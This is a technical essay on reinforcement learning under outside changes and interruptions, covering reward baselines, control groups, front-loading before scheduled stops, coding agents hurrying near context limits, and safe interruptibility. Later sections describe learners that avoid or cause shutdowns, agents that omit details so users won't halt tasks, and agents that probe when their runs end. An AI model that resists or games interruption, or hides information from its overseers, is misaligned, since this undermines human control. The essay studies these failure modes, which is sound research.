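A policy-gradient learner can correct for outside changes through its baseline. *Variance Reduction for Reinforcement Learning in Input-Driven Environments* (Mao, Venkatakrishnan and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of a program that assigns incoming jobs to one of two servers and receives less reward as more jobs wait. If a burst of large jobs arrives just after a good decision, the return will still be poor. The usual baseline is the average return from the current queue lengths, which doesn't account for the burst, so the good decision looks bad.

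A baseline b(s_t, z_t, z_{t+1}, …) can replace the ordinary one, which depends only on the state. It also depends on the inputs z that arrived, including those after the decision. The policy could not have used those later inputs when it acted, but the learner can, because it updates the policy afterwards from the log. If the inputs are independent of the action given the state, this adds no bias, because b is the same for every action and averages out of the update, as an ordinary baseline does.

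In the two-server simulation, the new baseline reduced the variance of the gradient by a factor of 50 and raised the final reward by 33%. Only the learner with the new baseline came close to the best policy, which is to choose the shorter queue. In simulated robot tasks with random wind, floating tiles or a moving target, the new baseline raised rewards by 25% to 200%.

*Counterfactual Credit Assignment in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Mesnard, Weber and colleagues, 2020) illustrates the same idea with a soccer game. Alice plays badly, but her team wins because of Megan, a teammate she had never met before. An ordinary learner would reinforce everything Alice did. A baseline that includes Megan's skill, which became clear only during the game, would have predicted the win, so Alice's actions would get little credit.

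For a continual learner, a good baseline can also prevent bias. Because of the lag in the loop, baselines average out only approximately. Suppose articles A and B both have a click rate of 5% after the jump, while the baseline is still 10%. The serving policy showed A 60% of the time, and the current model would show it 50% of the time. The average update to the model's preference for A is then proportional to

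$$(0.05 - 0.10)\,\big[0.6 \times 0.5 + 0.4 \times (-0.5)\big] = -0.005$$

so the learner turns away from A even though both articles are equally good. After a sudden rise in click rates, it would favor A for an equally bad reason. With an up-to-date baseline of 5%, the average update is zero.

Such a baseline is hard to learn. Mao and colleagues' methods replay the same input sequence many times, which is possible in a simulator or with recorded inputs, but a live site can't repeat the end of a tournament. They also tried a network that reads the whole sequence of inputs, but it didn't significantly improve results. A busy site can more simply use the average reward of the other decisions made in the same minute as the baseline. At 1,000 page views a minute and a click rate of 5%, that average is accurate to about 0.7 percentage points. The average must exclude the decision's own reward,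 or the learner would subtract part of the effect being measured.

### Removing rewards the policy cannot influence

Another approach changes the reward itself. Dietterich, Trimponias and Chen (2018), in *Discovering and Removing Exogenous State Variables and Rewards for Reinforcement Learning*, divide the state into a part x that develops regardless of the learner's actions and a part e that the actions can affect. They assume that the reward is a sum:

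$$r = r_{\text{exo}}(x) + r_{\text{end}}(e, x, a)$$

The total future value then divides into two sums in the same way. The exogenous sum is the same for every policy, so any policy that maximizes the endogenous sum also maximizes the total. The software learns to predict the reward from x alone and trains the policy on the difference between the actual and predicted rewards. It can also search the data for parts of the state that actions don't affect.

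They tested this on a mobile-phone network, where the learner sets the signal level at which phones may switch frequency bands. The number of users with slow connections depends heavily on how many people are using the network. In a simulator built from five days of data on 105 cells, learners that used the residual finished improving after 165 steps. A learner that used the full reward had made 73% of the improvement by then and needed another 90 steps for the rest.

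Removing the exogenous reward doesn't always speed up learning. The two parts can partly cancel each other, and removing one then makes the remaining reward noisier. Writing B for the total future reward from each part, removal reduces the variance only if

$$\mathrm{Var}[B_{\text{exo}}] > -2\,\mathrm{Cov}[B_{\text{exo}}, B_{\text{end}}]$$

In a toy problem that violated this condition, a learner given the true division learned more slowly than one using the full reward.

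Predicting rewards from outside conditions alone can also remove some of the policy's own effect. In the worked example, the average click rate is 10.1% before the jump and 5.45% after it. Subtracting these averages leaves the old policy with a pooled residual of −0.135 points and the new one with +0.135. The new policy correctly comes out ahead, but by only 0.27 points, while the true average gap is 0.75. This happens because the new policy has 90% of the traffic after the jump, so the average that the software subtracts mostly reflects that policy's own performance. If all traffic had switched from the old policy to the new one at the jump, each policy's residuals would average zero and would show no difference between the two.

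### A control group on a fixed policy

The simplest correction is to keep a small random share of traffic on a policy that doesn't change, as a control group. If the control group's click rate falls by half when everyone else's does, the latest policy version probably didn't cause the drop. In the example, the new policy earns 1.1 times as much as the control group both before and after the jump.

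A control group shows large changes quickly but small differences slowly. With 5% of the site's traffic, it gets 50 page views a minute. If the click rate halves, its clicks in ten minutes fall from about 50 to 25, which would rarely happen by chance. Confirming that the new policy's 5.5% click rate is better than the control's 5% takes almost six hours. Giving 5% of readers the control policy, whose click rate is one-eleventh lower, loses less than 0.5% of clicks.

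The fixed policy should be one that doesn't become outdated. The MSN model that went without updates decayed so fast that anyone using it as a control would mistake the decay for a change in readers. The editors' ranking would be a better choice, and the page views on which the example site picks an article at random would also work. The selection rule on those page views stays the same whatever the learner does, although their click rate still depends on which articles are available that day.

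### The queue after an outage

Downtime can leave work waiting, and the first policy back in service has to deal with it. Suppose a scheduler receives 100 jobs a minute and can process 120. After a one-hour outage, 6,000 jobs are waiting. The queue shrinks by 20 jobs a minute, so it takes five hours to clear. For a queue of q jobs, arrivals of λ a minute and a capacity of c, the total waiting time is roughly

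$$\frac{q^2}{2(c-\lambda)} = \frac{6{,}000^2}{2 \times 20} = 900{,}000 \text{ job-minutes}$$

Suppose engineers use the restart to deploy a better version that processes 125 jobs a minute. It clears the queue in four hours, with 720,000 job-minutes of waiting. But a learner that compares those four hours with the quiet hours before the outage will rate the new version as far worse than the old one.

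Making the queue length part of the state solves this if the learner has a sound estimate of the waiting to expect from a queue of 6,000 jobs, because it then compares the new version with that estimate. But the learner may never have seen a queue that long. If it has learned only from queues of up to 100 jobs and extrapolates linearly, it will expect about 15,000 job-minutes of waiting, and everything the policy does after the restart will look disastrous.

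A decision's baseline can also include the queue measured just before the decision, because the decision can't have affected it yet. The queue afterwards doesn't belong there because it is partly a result of the decision. If engineers subtracted each minute's waiting jobs as though they were outside conditions, a fast scheduler and a slow one would both score zero.

| Quantity | How to treat it | Why |
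|---|---|---|
| Queue just before a decision | State, and allowed in that decision's baseline | The decision cannot have changed it |
| Queue after the decision | State for later decisions, but not in the earlier decision's baseline | The decision may have changed it |
| New requests | Allowed in the baseline, even if they arrive later | Users would have sent them anyway |
| Retries | A result of earlier decisions | Slow service causes them |

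Mao and colleagues make the same division in their two-server example, where queue lengths are the state and arriving jobs are the input. *Is Pure Exploitation Sufficient in Exogenous MDPs with Linear Function Approximation?* (2026) makes a similar division for warehouses, where the stock on hand is part of the system and customer demand comes from outside it.

Retries can keep an outage going. When a server is slow, programs that rely on it give up waiting and send their requests again. *Formal Analysis of Metastable Failures in Software Systems* (2025) describes how this can keep queues full and useful work near zero long after the original cause has gone. *Characterizing Metastable Faults and Failures* (2026) simulates such a "retry storm", in which the backlog grows without limit after a large enough shock. In an example from *The Ghost in the Datacenter* (2026), a server that normally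 handles 300 requests a second gets 560, of which 280 are retries. The paper also cites a study of 22 such failures at 11 organizations, in which retries were the most common reason they continued. A policy that returns to service during a retry storm will earn almost no reward, whatever it does. If the log doesn't distinguish retries from new requests, the learner may also mistake load caused by slow service for outside demand.

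A shared queue also biases comparisons with a control group. If a new scheduler handles 95% of jobs and an old one handles the rest on the same servers, any improvement shortens the wait for both groups, so the measured difference is smaller than the true effect. *Experimenting Under Stochastic Congestion* (Li, Johari and colleagues, 2023) studies the usual remedy, a switchback experiment, which alternates the whole system between two settings. Its example is a single-server queue where customers see the price and the queue length before deciding whether to join. A higher price deters some customers directly but also shortens the queue, which attracts others.

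Li and colleagues show that the standard analysis, which compares the average number of customers served under each setting, wastes information. If a busy server handles μ customers an hour and is idle for a share π₀ of the time, the average number served per hour is

$$V = \mu\,(1 - \pi_0)$$

so the experimenter can measure idle time instead. An estimator that uses more of the queue's structure is at least as accurate as the standard one, and usually more so. It also works when each customer gets a random price, with no need to switch the whole system. In simulations, this design was particularly useful when demand changed over time.

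Switchbacks can give misleading results just after an outage. In the five-hour recovery above, the queue averages 5,400 jobs in the first hour and 4,200 in the second. If an experiment alternated hourly between two identical schedulers, the second would appear to reduce waiting by 22%. Engineers can avoid this by starting the experiment after the queue has cleared, or by comparing the waiting in each hour with the amount they would expect given the queue at the start of that hour.

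### When the policy caused part of the change

All these corrections depend on a judgment about what the policy can't influence. If the policy helped cause the change, the corrections can hide real harm. Suppose a scheduler chooses between heavy and light loading with equal probability. Heavy loading causes an overload 80% of the time and light loading 20% of the time. The reward is 0 in an overload and 1 otherwise. If the baseline treats the overload as an outside event, it will always equal the reward. The difference between them will then always be zero, so the scheduler will never learn to avoid heavy loading.

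Mesnard and colleagues give a correction for baselines that use information the action may have affected. Write Φ for that information, G for the return and V(x, Φ) for the expected return given both the situation and Φ. The learner replaces G − V(x, Φ) with

$$G - \frac{\pi(a \mid x)}{P(a \mid x, \Phi)}\,V(x, \Phi)$$

The denominator is the action's hindsight probability. Without an overload, this is 20% for heavy loading, so the ratio is 0.5/0.2 = 2.5 and heavy loading scores 1 − 2.5 = −1.5. Light loading scores 1 − 0.5/0.8 = 0.375. In an overload, both score 0. On average, these scores give the same update as the uncorrected rewards, which favor light loading. If the action has no effect on Φ, the ratio is 1 and the formula becomes an ordinary baseline. However, the correction can add a lot of noise, and the learner has to estimate the hindsight probability from data.

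Chandak and colleagues describe a slower kind of harm. A robot can do its daily task by walking, for a reward of 8, or by running, for a reward of 10. Running wears out the motors, which lowers the next day's rewards for both walking and running. A learner that treats the wear as an outside change will run every day, because running gives the higher reward on any given day. If each day of running lowers later rewards by 1%, the robot earns about 634 in 100 days, compared with 800 if it had walked every day.

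OPEN assumes that the way actions affect later performance stays fixed, even though performance changes. It first estimates how well a policy would have done in each past period, then estimates how that performance would have changed if the policy had been choosing the actions. The second step matters because if a robot mostly ran, and running wore it down, its log will show walking getting worse too, even though walking doesn't cause the wear. OPEN predicted future performance better than earlier methods in several simulated tasks. Like inverse-propensity weighting, it requires that every relevant action had a reasonable chance of being chosen in every period.

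An effect can also be negligible for one decision but large for a policy. Suppose a choice saves one user a second and delays each of 1,000 others by two milliseconds. The delays add up to two seconds, but each is too small to notice. A test of whether single decisions affect the average wait would probably detect no effect, and engineers would conclude that the average is safe to subtract. If the policy makes the same choice for everybody, each user saves one second and loses two, and subtracting the average wait removes the evidence of that loss.

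A control group can reveal gradual harm if the site keeps the same readers in it for months instead of reassigning them on every visit. If sensational headlines drive readers away over several weeks, readers in the control group will keep coming back while the others leave, whether or not the learner had any incentive to change its audience. This works only for harm that stays within one group. It would not help the robot, which on its walking days has to use the same motors it wore out by running.

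## Taking rewards early before an expected stop

A sensational headline gets a click now but loses the site some goodwill later. A learner that plans ahead weighs the click against the lost goodwill. But if the service stops in between and the software records the stop as a termination, the learner doesn't count the lost goodwill. A learner whose inputs predict the stop can then learn front-loading, which means taking reward before an expected stop in ways that reduce the reward after it.

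### When front-loading pays

Suppose a sensational article earns 1.2 now but lowers the next period's reward by 0.5, because annoyed readers click less. An ordinary article earns 1.0 and has no later effect. Let h be the probability the learner gives to the next period not counting. It prefers the sensational article when

$$0.2 > 0.5\,\gamma\,(1-h)$$

With γ = 0.99, this requires h to be above about 0.60. When h is zero, the discounted later loss is 0.495, more than twice the gain, so the learner shows the ordinary article.

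Since γ and h appear only as the product γ(1 − h), h acts as extra discounting. At h = 0.60, the learner makes the same choice as one with a discount factor of 0.396 and no stops. If the software codes every stop as a termination, h in a given situation settles near the share of past records from that situation that ended in a stop, without anyone programming it in.

How early front-loading starts depends on how long the loss lasts. Suppose a stop is certain and the same loss of 0.5 is spread over five periods, at 0.1 each. With two periods left after the current one, the learner counts a loss of 0.197, just under the gain of 0.2. With three left, it counts 0.294. It therefore shows sensational articles in the last three periods before the stop, instead of only in the last one as it does when the whole loss falls in a single period.

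A bandit learner ignores rewards in the next period, so it always shows the sensational article and doesn't change its behavior before a stop. Front-loading is a problem for learners that normally account for later losses.

### Cues, examples and missing costs

Rare stops without warning barely change the policy. If a service loses one hour a month at random and each period is an hour, h is 1/720. The effective discount factor falls from 0.99 to about 0.989, which matters only for choices that were already almost tied.

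For h to rise above 0.60 in particular periods, the learner needs a cue, such as the clock time of weekly maintenance, a maintenance flag among its inputs, or falling traffic as operators move users to other servers. The cue also has to be reliable. Suppose a stop follows one period in 500, and traffic drops before 80% of stops but also in 2% of other periods. The chance of a stop after a drop in traffic is then only about 7%. To reach 60%, the false alarm rate would have to be no more than about 0.1% of ordinary periods. A maintenance flag could easily be that reliable, but falling traffic probably isn't.

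The policy must also be able to act differently when the cue is present, and it needs examples to learn from. If the news site stops for maintenance once a week, it gets 10,000 of its 10 million weekly page views in the ten minutes before the stop. An article with a 3.3% chance of appearing is shown about 330 times in those ten minutes. A learner could need many weeks to find a pattern in so few examples, unless it generalizes from other stops.

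Finally, the later cost has to be missing from the record of the decision that caused it. Whether it is missing depends on how the software codes the stop. If a period is a minute and the service is down for two hours, the three treatments of a stop give these results:

| Treatment of the stop | Weight on the next period | Later cost counted | Preferred article |
|---|---|---|---|
| Termination | 0 | 0 | Sensational |
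| Gap of 120 periods | 0.30 | 0.15 | Sensational |
| Truncation | 0.99 | 0.495 | Ordinary |

The gap treatment also produces front-loading here, as it would for any gap longer than 91 periods. That is the right response if readers' annoyance fades during the outage, or if the operator cares much less about rewards two hours later. But engineers often choose γ to make learning stable, and readers may be just as annoyed when the site returns, in which case the discounting gives their annoyance too little weight.

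The later drop in clicks can also appear in another record. If engineers deploy a new policy version during the stop, the old version's records show rewards of 1.2 and the new version starts with readers who click less. If the same version resumes, the learner may attribute the drop to the first decisions after the restart.

### When the stop really is the end

Taking rewards early can be the correct policy when a stop is expected. The Last Moment problem, a toy environment by Pardo and colleagues, is a two-state example. The learner starts in state A, where it can stay for no reward or jump to state B for a reward of 1. It can't leave B, and it gets a reward of −1 at every later step. The episode ends after a fixed number of steps, so the best policy is to wait until the last step and then jump. In any episode longer than two steps, a learner that can't tell how much time remains does best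 to stay in A.

If the process continued after the time limit, the same jump would be a bad choice. With γ = 0.99, staying in the trap forever is worth −100, so the jump is worth 1 − 99 = −98. A learner should then jump only if it is about 99% sure that nothing after the limit counts. The larger the later harm, the more reliable the cue must be to justify taking the reward early.

In their Queue of Cars problem, a driver stuck behind slow traffic is nine places from an exit and earns a reward only by reaching it. Waiting in the queue moves the car forward one place half the time. Overtaking moves it forward one place 80% of the time but has a 10% chance of a collision, which ends the episode. Suppose overtaking leaves the car where it is the other 10% of the time, and the exit is one place away. With one step left, overtaking is better because it succeeds 80% of the time, compared with 50%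 for waiting. With two steps left, waiting first and overtaking only if the car hasn't moved succeeds 90% of the time, compared with 88% for overtaking immediately and trying again if the car hasn't moved.

A learner that received the remaining time as an input learned this kind of policy, taking more risks as the deadline approached. Learners without that input settled on fixed mixtures of safe and dangerous moves, and the mixture varied with the random seed. Taking the risk makes sense when missing the deadline means never reaching the exit. If the run only paused at the deadline and the car kept its place, the driver could wait in the queue and arrive safely.

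Hopper, the simulated one-legged robot, was told how much time remained in each 300-step episode. It learned to throw itself forward just before the limit, which Pardo and colleagues call a "photo finish". The dive gains distance, and the robot falls after the episode has ended. They point out that the policy would be useless for a robot that had to keep moving. These three results come from toy or simulated environments with fixed time limits, so they demonstrate the mechanism but not how common it is in deployed systems.

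### What the remaining time adds

When a task has a real time limit, knowing the remaining time keeps a learner from averaging the values of situations that look the same but have different amounts of time left, as in the Two-Goal Gridworld. Pardo and colleagues also tested this input on 19 simulated control tasks and found better and steadier learning on several. On some tasks, the learner without the input did as well at first and then stalled. As it improved, it fell over less and reached the time limit more often, so similar-looking states gave increasingly inconsistent returns.

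The benefit also appears in language models. *Timely Machine*, a 2026 paper on reasoning under time budgets, trained an 8-billion-parameter model to check its remaining time with a tool. With its time budget cut by a quarter, the model adjusted its reasoning and finished more tasks on time than a comparable model without the training.

In a continuing task with wrongly coded stops, the same input, the remaining time, makes front-loading possible. Suppose a service stops once every 1,000 periods and the software codes each stop as a termination. Without a cue, the learner spreads the error evenly, as if h were 0.001 in every period, and its choices hardly change. With the remaining time as an input, h is 1 in the last period and 0 in the others. The log contains the same number of wrong records either way, but with this input the error is concentrated in the last period, where it can change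 a decision.

Engineers therefore have to decide whether the stop is a real end before adding this input. The end of a reader's visit is a borderline case because the reader may return the next day. A recommender that treats every visit as a separate task would have an incentive to take rewards early as each visit nears its end.

### Language models in games with a known end

Repeated games offer a direct way to test whether a system responds to h. In the prisoner's dilemma, two players each choose to cooperate or defect. Both get 3 points if they cooperate and 1 if they defect. If only one defects, that player gets 5 and the other gets 0. Suppose the opponent plays tit for tat, which means copying the other player's last move. A single defection then gains 2 points now and costs 3 in the next round, so without further discounting it pays when

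$$2 > 3\,(1-h)$$

or when the chance of the game ending is above one third.

In *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models*, Payne and Alloui-Cros (2025) told models that each round had a 10%, 25% or 75% chance of being the last. The models played many opponents, including tit for tat. Google's Gemini defected more as the chance rose, and its written explanations cited the risk that the game would end. OpenAI's model stayed cooperative even at 75%, where defection is the better choice.

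Some models cooperate much less in the last round of a game when they know it is the last. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026) analyzes 7,668 ten-round games played by 25 models. One group cooperated more than half the time in round 9 and less than 10% of the time in round 10. Another group still cooperated in most of its final rounds, when the opponent could no longer retaliate. Smaller models may not use knowledge of the end. In *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026), they behaved the same whether or not the game had a known end.

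If the goal is to score points, defecting in the final round is a correct response, because the game really is ending. The models also learned about the end from a written prompt. The experiments therefore show that some models can act on such a cue, but they don't test whether retraining on records full of outages would teach a model to do so.

### Agents that hurry near a limit

The closest evidence from systems in use concerns coding agents and their context windows, the amount of text a language model can process at once. When the window fills up, the harness (the software that runs the agent's tools and manages its text) can replace older text with a summary, which is called compaction. For an agent with compaction, reaching the limit is a truncation because the work continues afterwards.

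In September 2025, Cognition rebuilt its coding agent Devin for Anthropic's new model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, and reported that the model managed its own context in surprising ways. According to Kellogg's summary of the company's account in *Sonnet 4.5 is not fungible* (2025), the model was aware of its context length and summarized aggressively near the end. Cognition called this behavior "context anxiety".

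Anthropic described a similar problem in its own long-running coding agents, which began to wrap up their work as they approached what they took to be their token limit. Anthropic's *The evolution of agentic surfaces* adds that the agents stopped early even though they had room left. Sonnet 4.5 can track its remaining token budget throughout a conversation, so it has a built-in cue that the limit is near.

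Compaction didn't solve the problem, so Anthropic's engineers cleared the context window and started a fresh agent with written notes on the state of the work. This worked, but it made the system slower and more complicated, and it used more tokens. The resets soon became "dead weight", as Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* puts it, because Claude Opus 4.5 didn't hurry when the engineers used it in the same harness.

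These are engineers' observations, without published rates or a controlled comparison. In *Lost in Context*, Igbinedion, Ross and colleagues (2026) measured a related behavior using the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of disks between pegs. They gave six models puzzles that fit well within the models' token limits, then looked for reasoning that claimed the task was too long. Such claims accounted for 73% of Claude Sonnet 3.7's failures and 66% of DeepSeek R1's, but only 11% of Sonnet 4.5's. After adjusting for the model and the puzzle's size, accuracy was 15 percentage points lower when the reasoning included such a claim.

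Igbinedion and colleagues attribute the behavior partly to models misjudging how many tokens they have used. When models expressed the worry, they overestimated this number by 24%, and when they didn't, they underestimated it by 19%. But the models gave these estimates after finishing, so the estimates may be a result of giving up rather than a cause.

More recent models vary widely in how they respond to running low on context. In *Letting Models Manage Their Own Context*, Devoto, Vem and colleagues (2026) gave four models a tool for compacting their own context and warned them when space was running out. With a 64,000-token window, Claude Opus 5.5 mostly gave a final answer when warned, while GPT-6.1 Sol, Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4 Pro mostly compacted and carried on. Opus 5.5 used the tool in only 4% of tasks, compared with 42–53% for the others. Stopping may have been partly sensible, because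 requests that repeatedly exceeded the limit counted as wrong answers.

None of this shows that an agent learned to hurry from wrongly coded stops. That could happen if training tasks ended at the context limit and unfinished work earned nothing, since h would then be close to 1 near the limit. The agent would keep hurrying in a harness where reaching the limit no longer ends the task. Devoto and colleagues suggest, but didn't test, another possible cause of early compaction, that training penalized Kimi K3 for long outputs.

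Agents also sometimes stop early for reasons other than a deadline. In *AgentTime*, Ofengenden and Andriushchenko (2026) asked agents to work for set periods, from about a minute to 60 hours. Claude Fable 5.1 mostly worked for as long as the task needed, whatever the request. On the longest request for each task, it stopped early 89% of the time, typically after about 30% of the period, and it ran over on most of the shortest requests. When asked to work 16 times as long on the same task, it worked only 1.9 times as long, compared with 12.1 times for GPT-6 Astra.

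It is still unknown whether deployed recommenders take rewards early before scheduled downtime. None of the experiments at MSN, Twitter, Alibaba, Kuaishou and Amazon compared a system's recommendations just before downtime with its recommendations at other times.

### Putting the later cost back

The most direct remedy is to bootstrap over the stop, which restores the weight of 0.99 in the table. This works only if the value estimate reflects the harm. A learner that uses multi-step returns observes the drop of 0.5 directly on ordinary days, but at a stop it has only the estimated value of the final state. If that state doesn't include which article the reader has just seen, the estimate is the same after either one, and the sensational article keeps its advantage of 0.2. Engineers can add each reader's recent articles to the state, but the learner then needs enough data to estimate their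 effect.

Alternatively, the join service can keep the last records before the stop open and add the reader's reward from the first period after the restart. This assigns the actual loss of reward to the decision that caused it. The learner has to wait until the service is running again, and the outage itself may put readers off. If the outage lowers everyone's reward by 0.3, the reward after the restart is 0.7 for returning readers who saw the ordinary article and 0.2 for those who saw the sensational one. The difference is still 0.5, so the comparison remains fair as long as both articles appeared at about the same time before the stop. Readers who never return must count as zeros, because leaving them out would hide the damage done by the most harmful articles.

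For language-model agents, telling the model what happens at the context limit may be enough. Anthropic advises developers whose harness compacts context to say so in the prompt, since the model may otherwise try to finish early. Instructions clearly affect when models compact. When Devoto and colleagues told models to consider compacting only once the window was 85% full, Kimi K3's median first compaction came at 84% of a 128,000-token window. Without that instruction, it came at 29%, and both Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4 Pro scored about 8 points lower than with automatic compaction in windows of that size or larger.

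Training can also reduce hurrying, depending on the examples used. Igbinedion and colleagues trained a smaller model on correct solutions that contained no worries about length. On puzzles with five disks, which it had not seen in training, the rate of such worries fell from 28% to 12%. Accuracy rose from 77% to 83%, only two more puzzles out of 30. Training on all correct solutions, including those that contained worries about length, lowered accuracy to 47%. A continual learner that reinforces every success could similarly strengthen hurrying, because hurried answers are sometimes right.

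### Hiding the cue or making it unreliable

Engineers can remove the maintenance flag from the policy's inputs, but the policy may still be able to predict the stop from other inputs. Pardo and colleagues note that a learner can infer the time from anything correlated with it, such as how far a robot has traveled. On the news site, the hour and the day of the week would be enough to predict weekly maintenance. A capable agent may even look for the information. Ofengenden and Andriushchenko cite a public investigation into agents that used an external "heartbeat" to probe when their runs would end. The agents are believed to come from internal OpenAI runs.

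Hiding the cue can also hurt performance when the policy has good reasons to use it. A job scheduler should know about maintenance so that it doesn't start a six-hour job an hour beforehand. *Real-Time Deadlines Reveal Fragile Temporal Adaptation in LLM Strategic Dialogues* (Sehgal, Guntuku and Ungar, 2026) measured how much this kind of information helps in simulated job negotiations. Pairs of GPT-5.1 agents reached a deal 4% of the time when they knew only the total time allowed, and 32% of the time when every message included the time remaining. The quality of their offers barely changed. When the limit was on the number of turns instead, they reached a deal at least 98% of the time.

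Randomizing when maintenance starts can reduce front-loading without eliminating it. Suppose maintenance starts after one of ten periods, each equally likely. In the first period, h is 10%. It rises with each period that passes without a stop, reaching 50% in the ninth and 100% in the tenth. The learner in the example crosses its 60% threshold only in the tenth period, so it front-loads before one stop in ten instead of before every stop.

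To remove even that, the operators could start maintenance with a probability of 10% after every period. Then h never rises above 10%. But there is a 35% chance that maintenance still hasn't started after 10 periods and a 12% chance after 20, which is inconvenient for the people who carry it out.

False announcements have a similar effect. If more than 40% of maintenance flags are not followed by a stop, the value of h after a flag drops below 0.60 and the learner goes back to ordinary articles. The flag then becomes less useful to the job scheduler and anyone else who relies on it.

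### Testing for front-loading

Operators usually schedule maintenance for quiet hours, when the audience may be different, so a rise in sensational articles beforehand isn't proof of front-loading. The test has to vary only the information the policy receives about the stop. Sehgal and colleagues did this for deadlines by giving some agents updates on the remaining time and others none. *Reasonably reasoning AI agents can avoid game-theoretic failures in zero-shot, provably* (2026) recommends a related design for research on repeated games, pairing games that end at random with otherwise identical games of fixed length.

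On the news site, the maintenance flag is an input, so engineers can switch it on for a random half of readers before the same stop. Each half accounts for about 5,000 page views in the last ten minutes. If the policy shows sensational articles on 12% of page views with the flag and 10% without it, the difference is unlikely to be due to chance.

Engineers should then follow both halves after the restart. If the flag increased clicks before the stop and reduced them afterwards, the policy was front-loading. But the later drop will be hard to detect, because with only 2% more readers seeing the sensational article, the average reward in the next period falls by only 0.01. The site may have to combine results from many stops.

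Splitting readers by the flag would miss a policy that relies on the clock, because the time is the same for both halves. To detect such a policy, engineers need to compare announced stops at the usual hour with unannounced stops at random hours, and with ordinary days at the same times. All page views before one stop share the same conditions, so the sample size is the number of stops. A site with one stop a week gets only 26 of each kind in a year. It can collect evidence faster by leaving the service running at the usual maintenance hour in some weeks. If the policy still favors sensational articles then, the stop can't be the cause, and the learner also observes the losses those articles cause.

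## Learning to avoid or bring about interruptions

A front-loading policy treats the stop as fixed and changes what it does beforehand. Some policies can also influence whether the stop happens. For example, a robot can avoid places where its operator tends to switch it off, and a coding agent can omit details from its messages that make users halt a task. If stops change the logged rewards, a learner can acquire such habits without anyone intending it.

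### How a stop can repel or attract

*Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) gives the example of a warehouse robot that earns 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors and 1 for bringing in a box from outside. It rains half the time, and if the robot is outside when it rains, the operator shuts it down and carries it in, for no reward. If each job counts as one decision, a trip outside averages 0.5, so the robot learns to stay indoors, even though its designers set the rewards so that it would go out.

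A system can also learn to bring about stops. Orseau and Armstrong mention a program that learned to pause Tetris forever, because a paused game can't be lost. The same thing can happen when software codes a stop as a termination, which gives everything after it a value of zero. Suppose a delivery robot loses 1 point for every minute it is late and has 20 more minutes of delay ahead. With γ = 0.99, the discounted penalty is about −18. If pressing the emergency stop ends the record, pressing it appears to avoid this penalty, even if the robot is just as late when somebody restarts it.

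Coding a stop as a termination sets the value of the future after it to zero, so the learner has an incentive to avoid the stop when continuing is worth more than zero and to cause it when continuing is worth less. With reward centering, zero is the value of an average future, so the learner has an incentive to cause a stop in any situation that is worse than average.

Bootstrapping at the stop corrects both errors if the log breaks off there. But operators often interrupt a system by making it do something else for a while, such as backing away from an edge, and the log continues during the interruption.

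### Safe interruptibility

Orseau and Armstrong treat an interruption as a temporary change of policy. A function I(s), between 0 and 1, marks the situations that call for one. The interruption policy π^INT then takes over from the base policy π, and a limit θ_t keeps this from happening every time. The system's actions follow

$$\pi_{\theta}(a \mid s) = \theta_t I(s)\,\pi^{\text{INT}}(a \mid s) + \big(1-\theta_t I(s)\big)\,\pi(a \mid s)$$

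The base policy is safely interruptible if, for every choice of I and π^INT, some sequence of θ_t rising to 1 makes

$$\lim_{t\to\infty}\big[V^{*}(h_t) - V^{\pi}(h_t)\big] = 0$$

Here h_t is the history up to time t, including all the interruptions. V* is the value of the best policy from that point on, and V^π is the value of the base policy. Both values assume no further interruptions. The learner must eventually act as well as if nobody would interrupt it again, however often the operator has already stepped in. A weaker version of the definition requires only that the average gap between V* and V^π over time shrinks to zero.

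θ_t is the probability that the system obeys the button once somebody has pressed it. This limit on obedience is needed because a learner has to try things to learn their value. If the operator stops the robot at the door every time, it never finds out that boxes outside are worth more. In one schedule that works, the learner explores with probability 1/√n on its nth visit to a situation and ignores the button with the same probability. With m possible actions, each has a chance of at least 1/(mn) of being tried on that visit. These chances add up to infinity over time, so the learner keeps trying every action.

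On this schedule, the system could ignore 10% of button presses on the hundredth visit and 1% on the ten-thousandth. Those rates are hard to accept for a machine that can hurt someone. Orseau and Armstrong leave open whether θ_t can rise faster.

"Safely Interruptible Agents" also proves that an idealized agent can satisfy the weaker definition of safe interruptibility. This agent learns to act optimally in every deterministic computable environment, though no real computer could run it. High capability alone therefore doesn't make an agent resist interruption. But the proof lets θ_t, the probability that the agent obeys a press, rise only as 1 − 1/log(t + 1), so the agent could still ignore about 7% of presses after a million steps.

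### One transition, three targets

Q-learning and Sarsa are two common algorithms that estimate Q(s, a), the return to expect after taking action a in state s. Their targets differ in the next action they use:

$$y_{\text{Q-learning}} = r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a'), \qquad y_{\text{Sarsa}} = r + \gamma\, Q(s',a_{t+1})$$

where a_{t+1} is the action that the system really took next. Orseau and Armstrong also define Safe Sarsa, which draws the next action from the base policy, whatever the operator made the system do.

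Suppose the warehouse robot goes outside and gets an immediate reward of 0. Outside, its estimate is 10 for carrying a box and 4 for standing still. It starts to rain, and the operator makes the robot stand still. The robot explores 10% of the time by picking one of the two actions at random, and γ is 0.99.

| Algorithm | Next action in the target | Target for going outside |
|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | The best one, carrying a box | 9.9 |
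| Sarsa | The one the robot took, standing still | 4.0 |
| Safe Sarsa | One drawn from the robot's own policy | 9.6 on average |

If the operator intervenes half the time, Sarsa's targets average about 6.8. Sarsa therefore keeps the robot inside if sorting boxes there is worth 8, while the other two send it out.

Orseau and Armstrong prove that Q-learning and Safe Sarsa are safely interruptible and that ordinary Sarsa is not. Their counterexample has two states and γ = 0.5. One policy earns 0.9 at every step, for a value of 1.8. The other earns 1 at every step, for a value of 2, but passes through a state where the operator may force an action that earns nothing. If the operator does so at least half the time, the second policy is worth no more than 1.75. Sarsa therefore settles on the first policy and never returns to the state where the operator interrupts. The proofs cover problems with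 finitely many states and actions, with a separate value estimate for each state-action pair.

Q-learning can learn from actions that another policy chose, so a good simulator could in principle supply the experience that a fully reliable stop button would prevent the agent from having.

### The objective matters more than the data

On-policy algorithms, such as Sarsa, learn the value of the policy that is acting. Q-learning is off-policy because it learns the value of the best policy while a different one acts. Langlois and Everitt (2021), in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, show that this difference doesn't explain why Q-learning ignores interruptions, contrary to a 2017 suggestion by Leike and colleagues.

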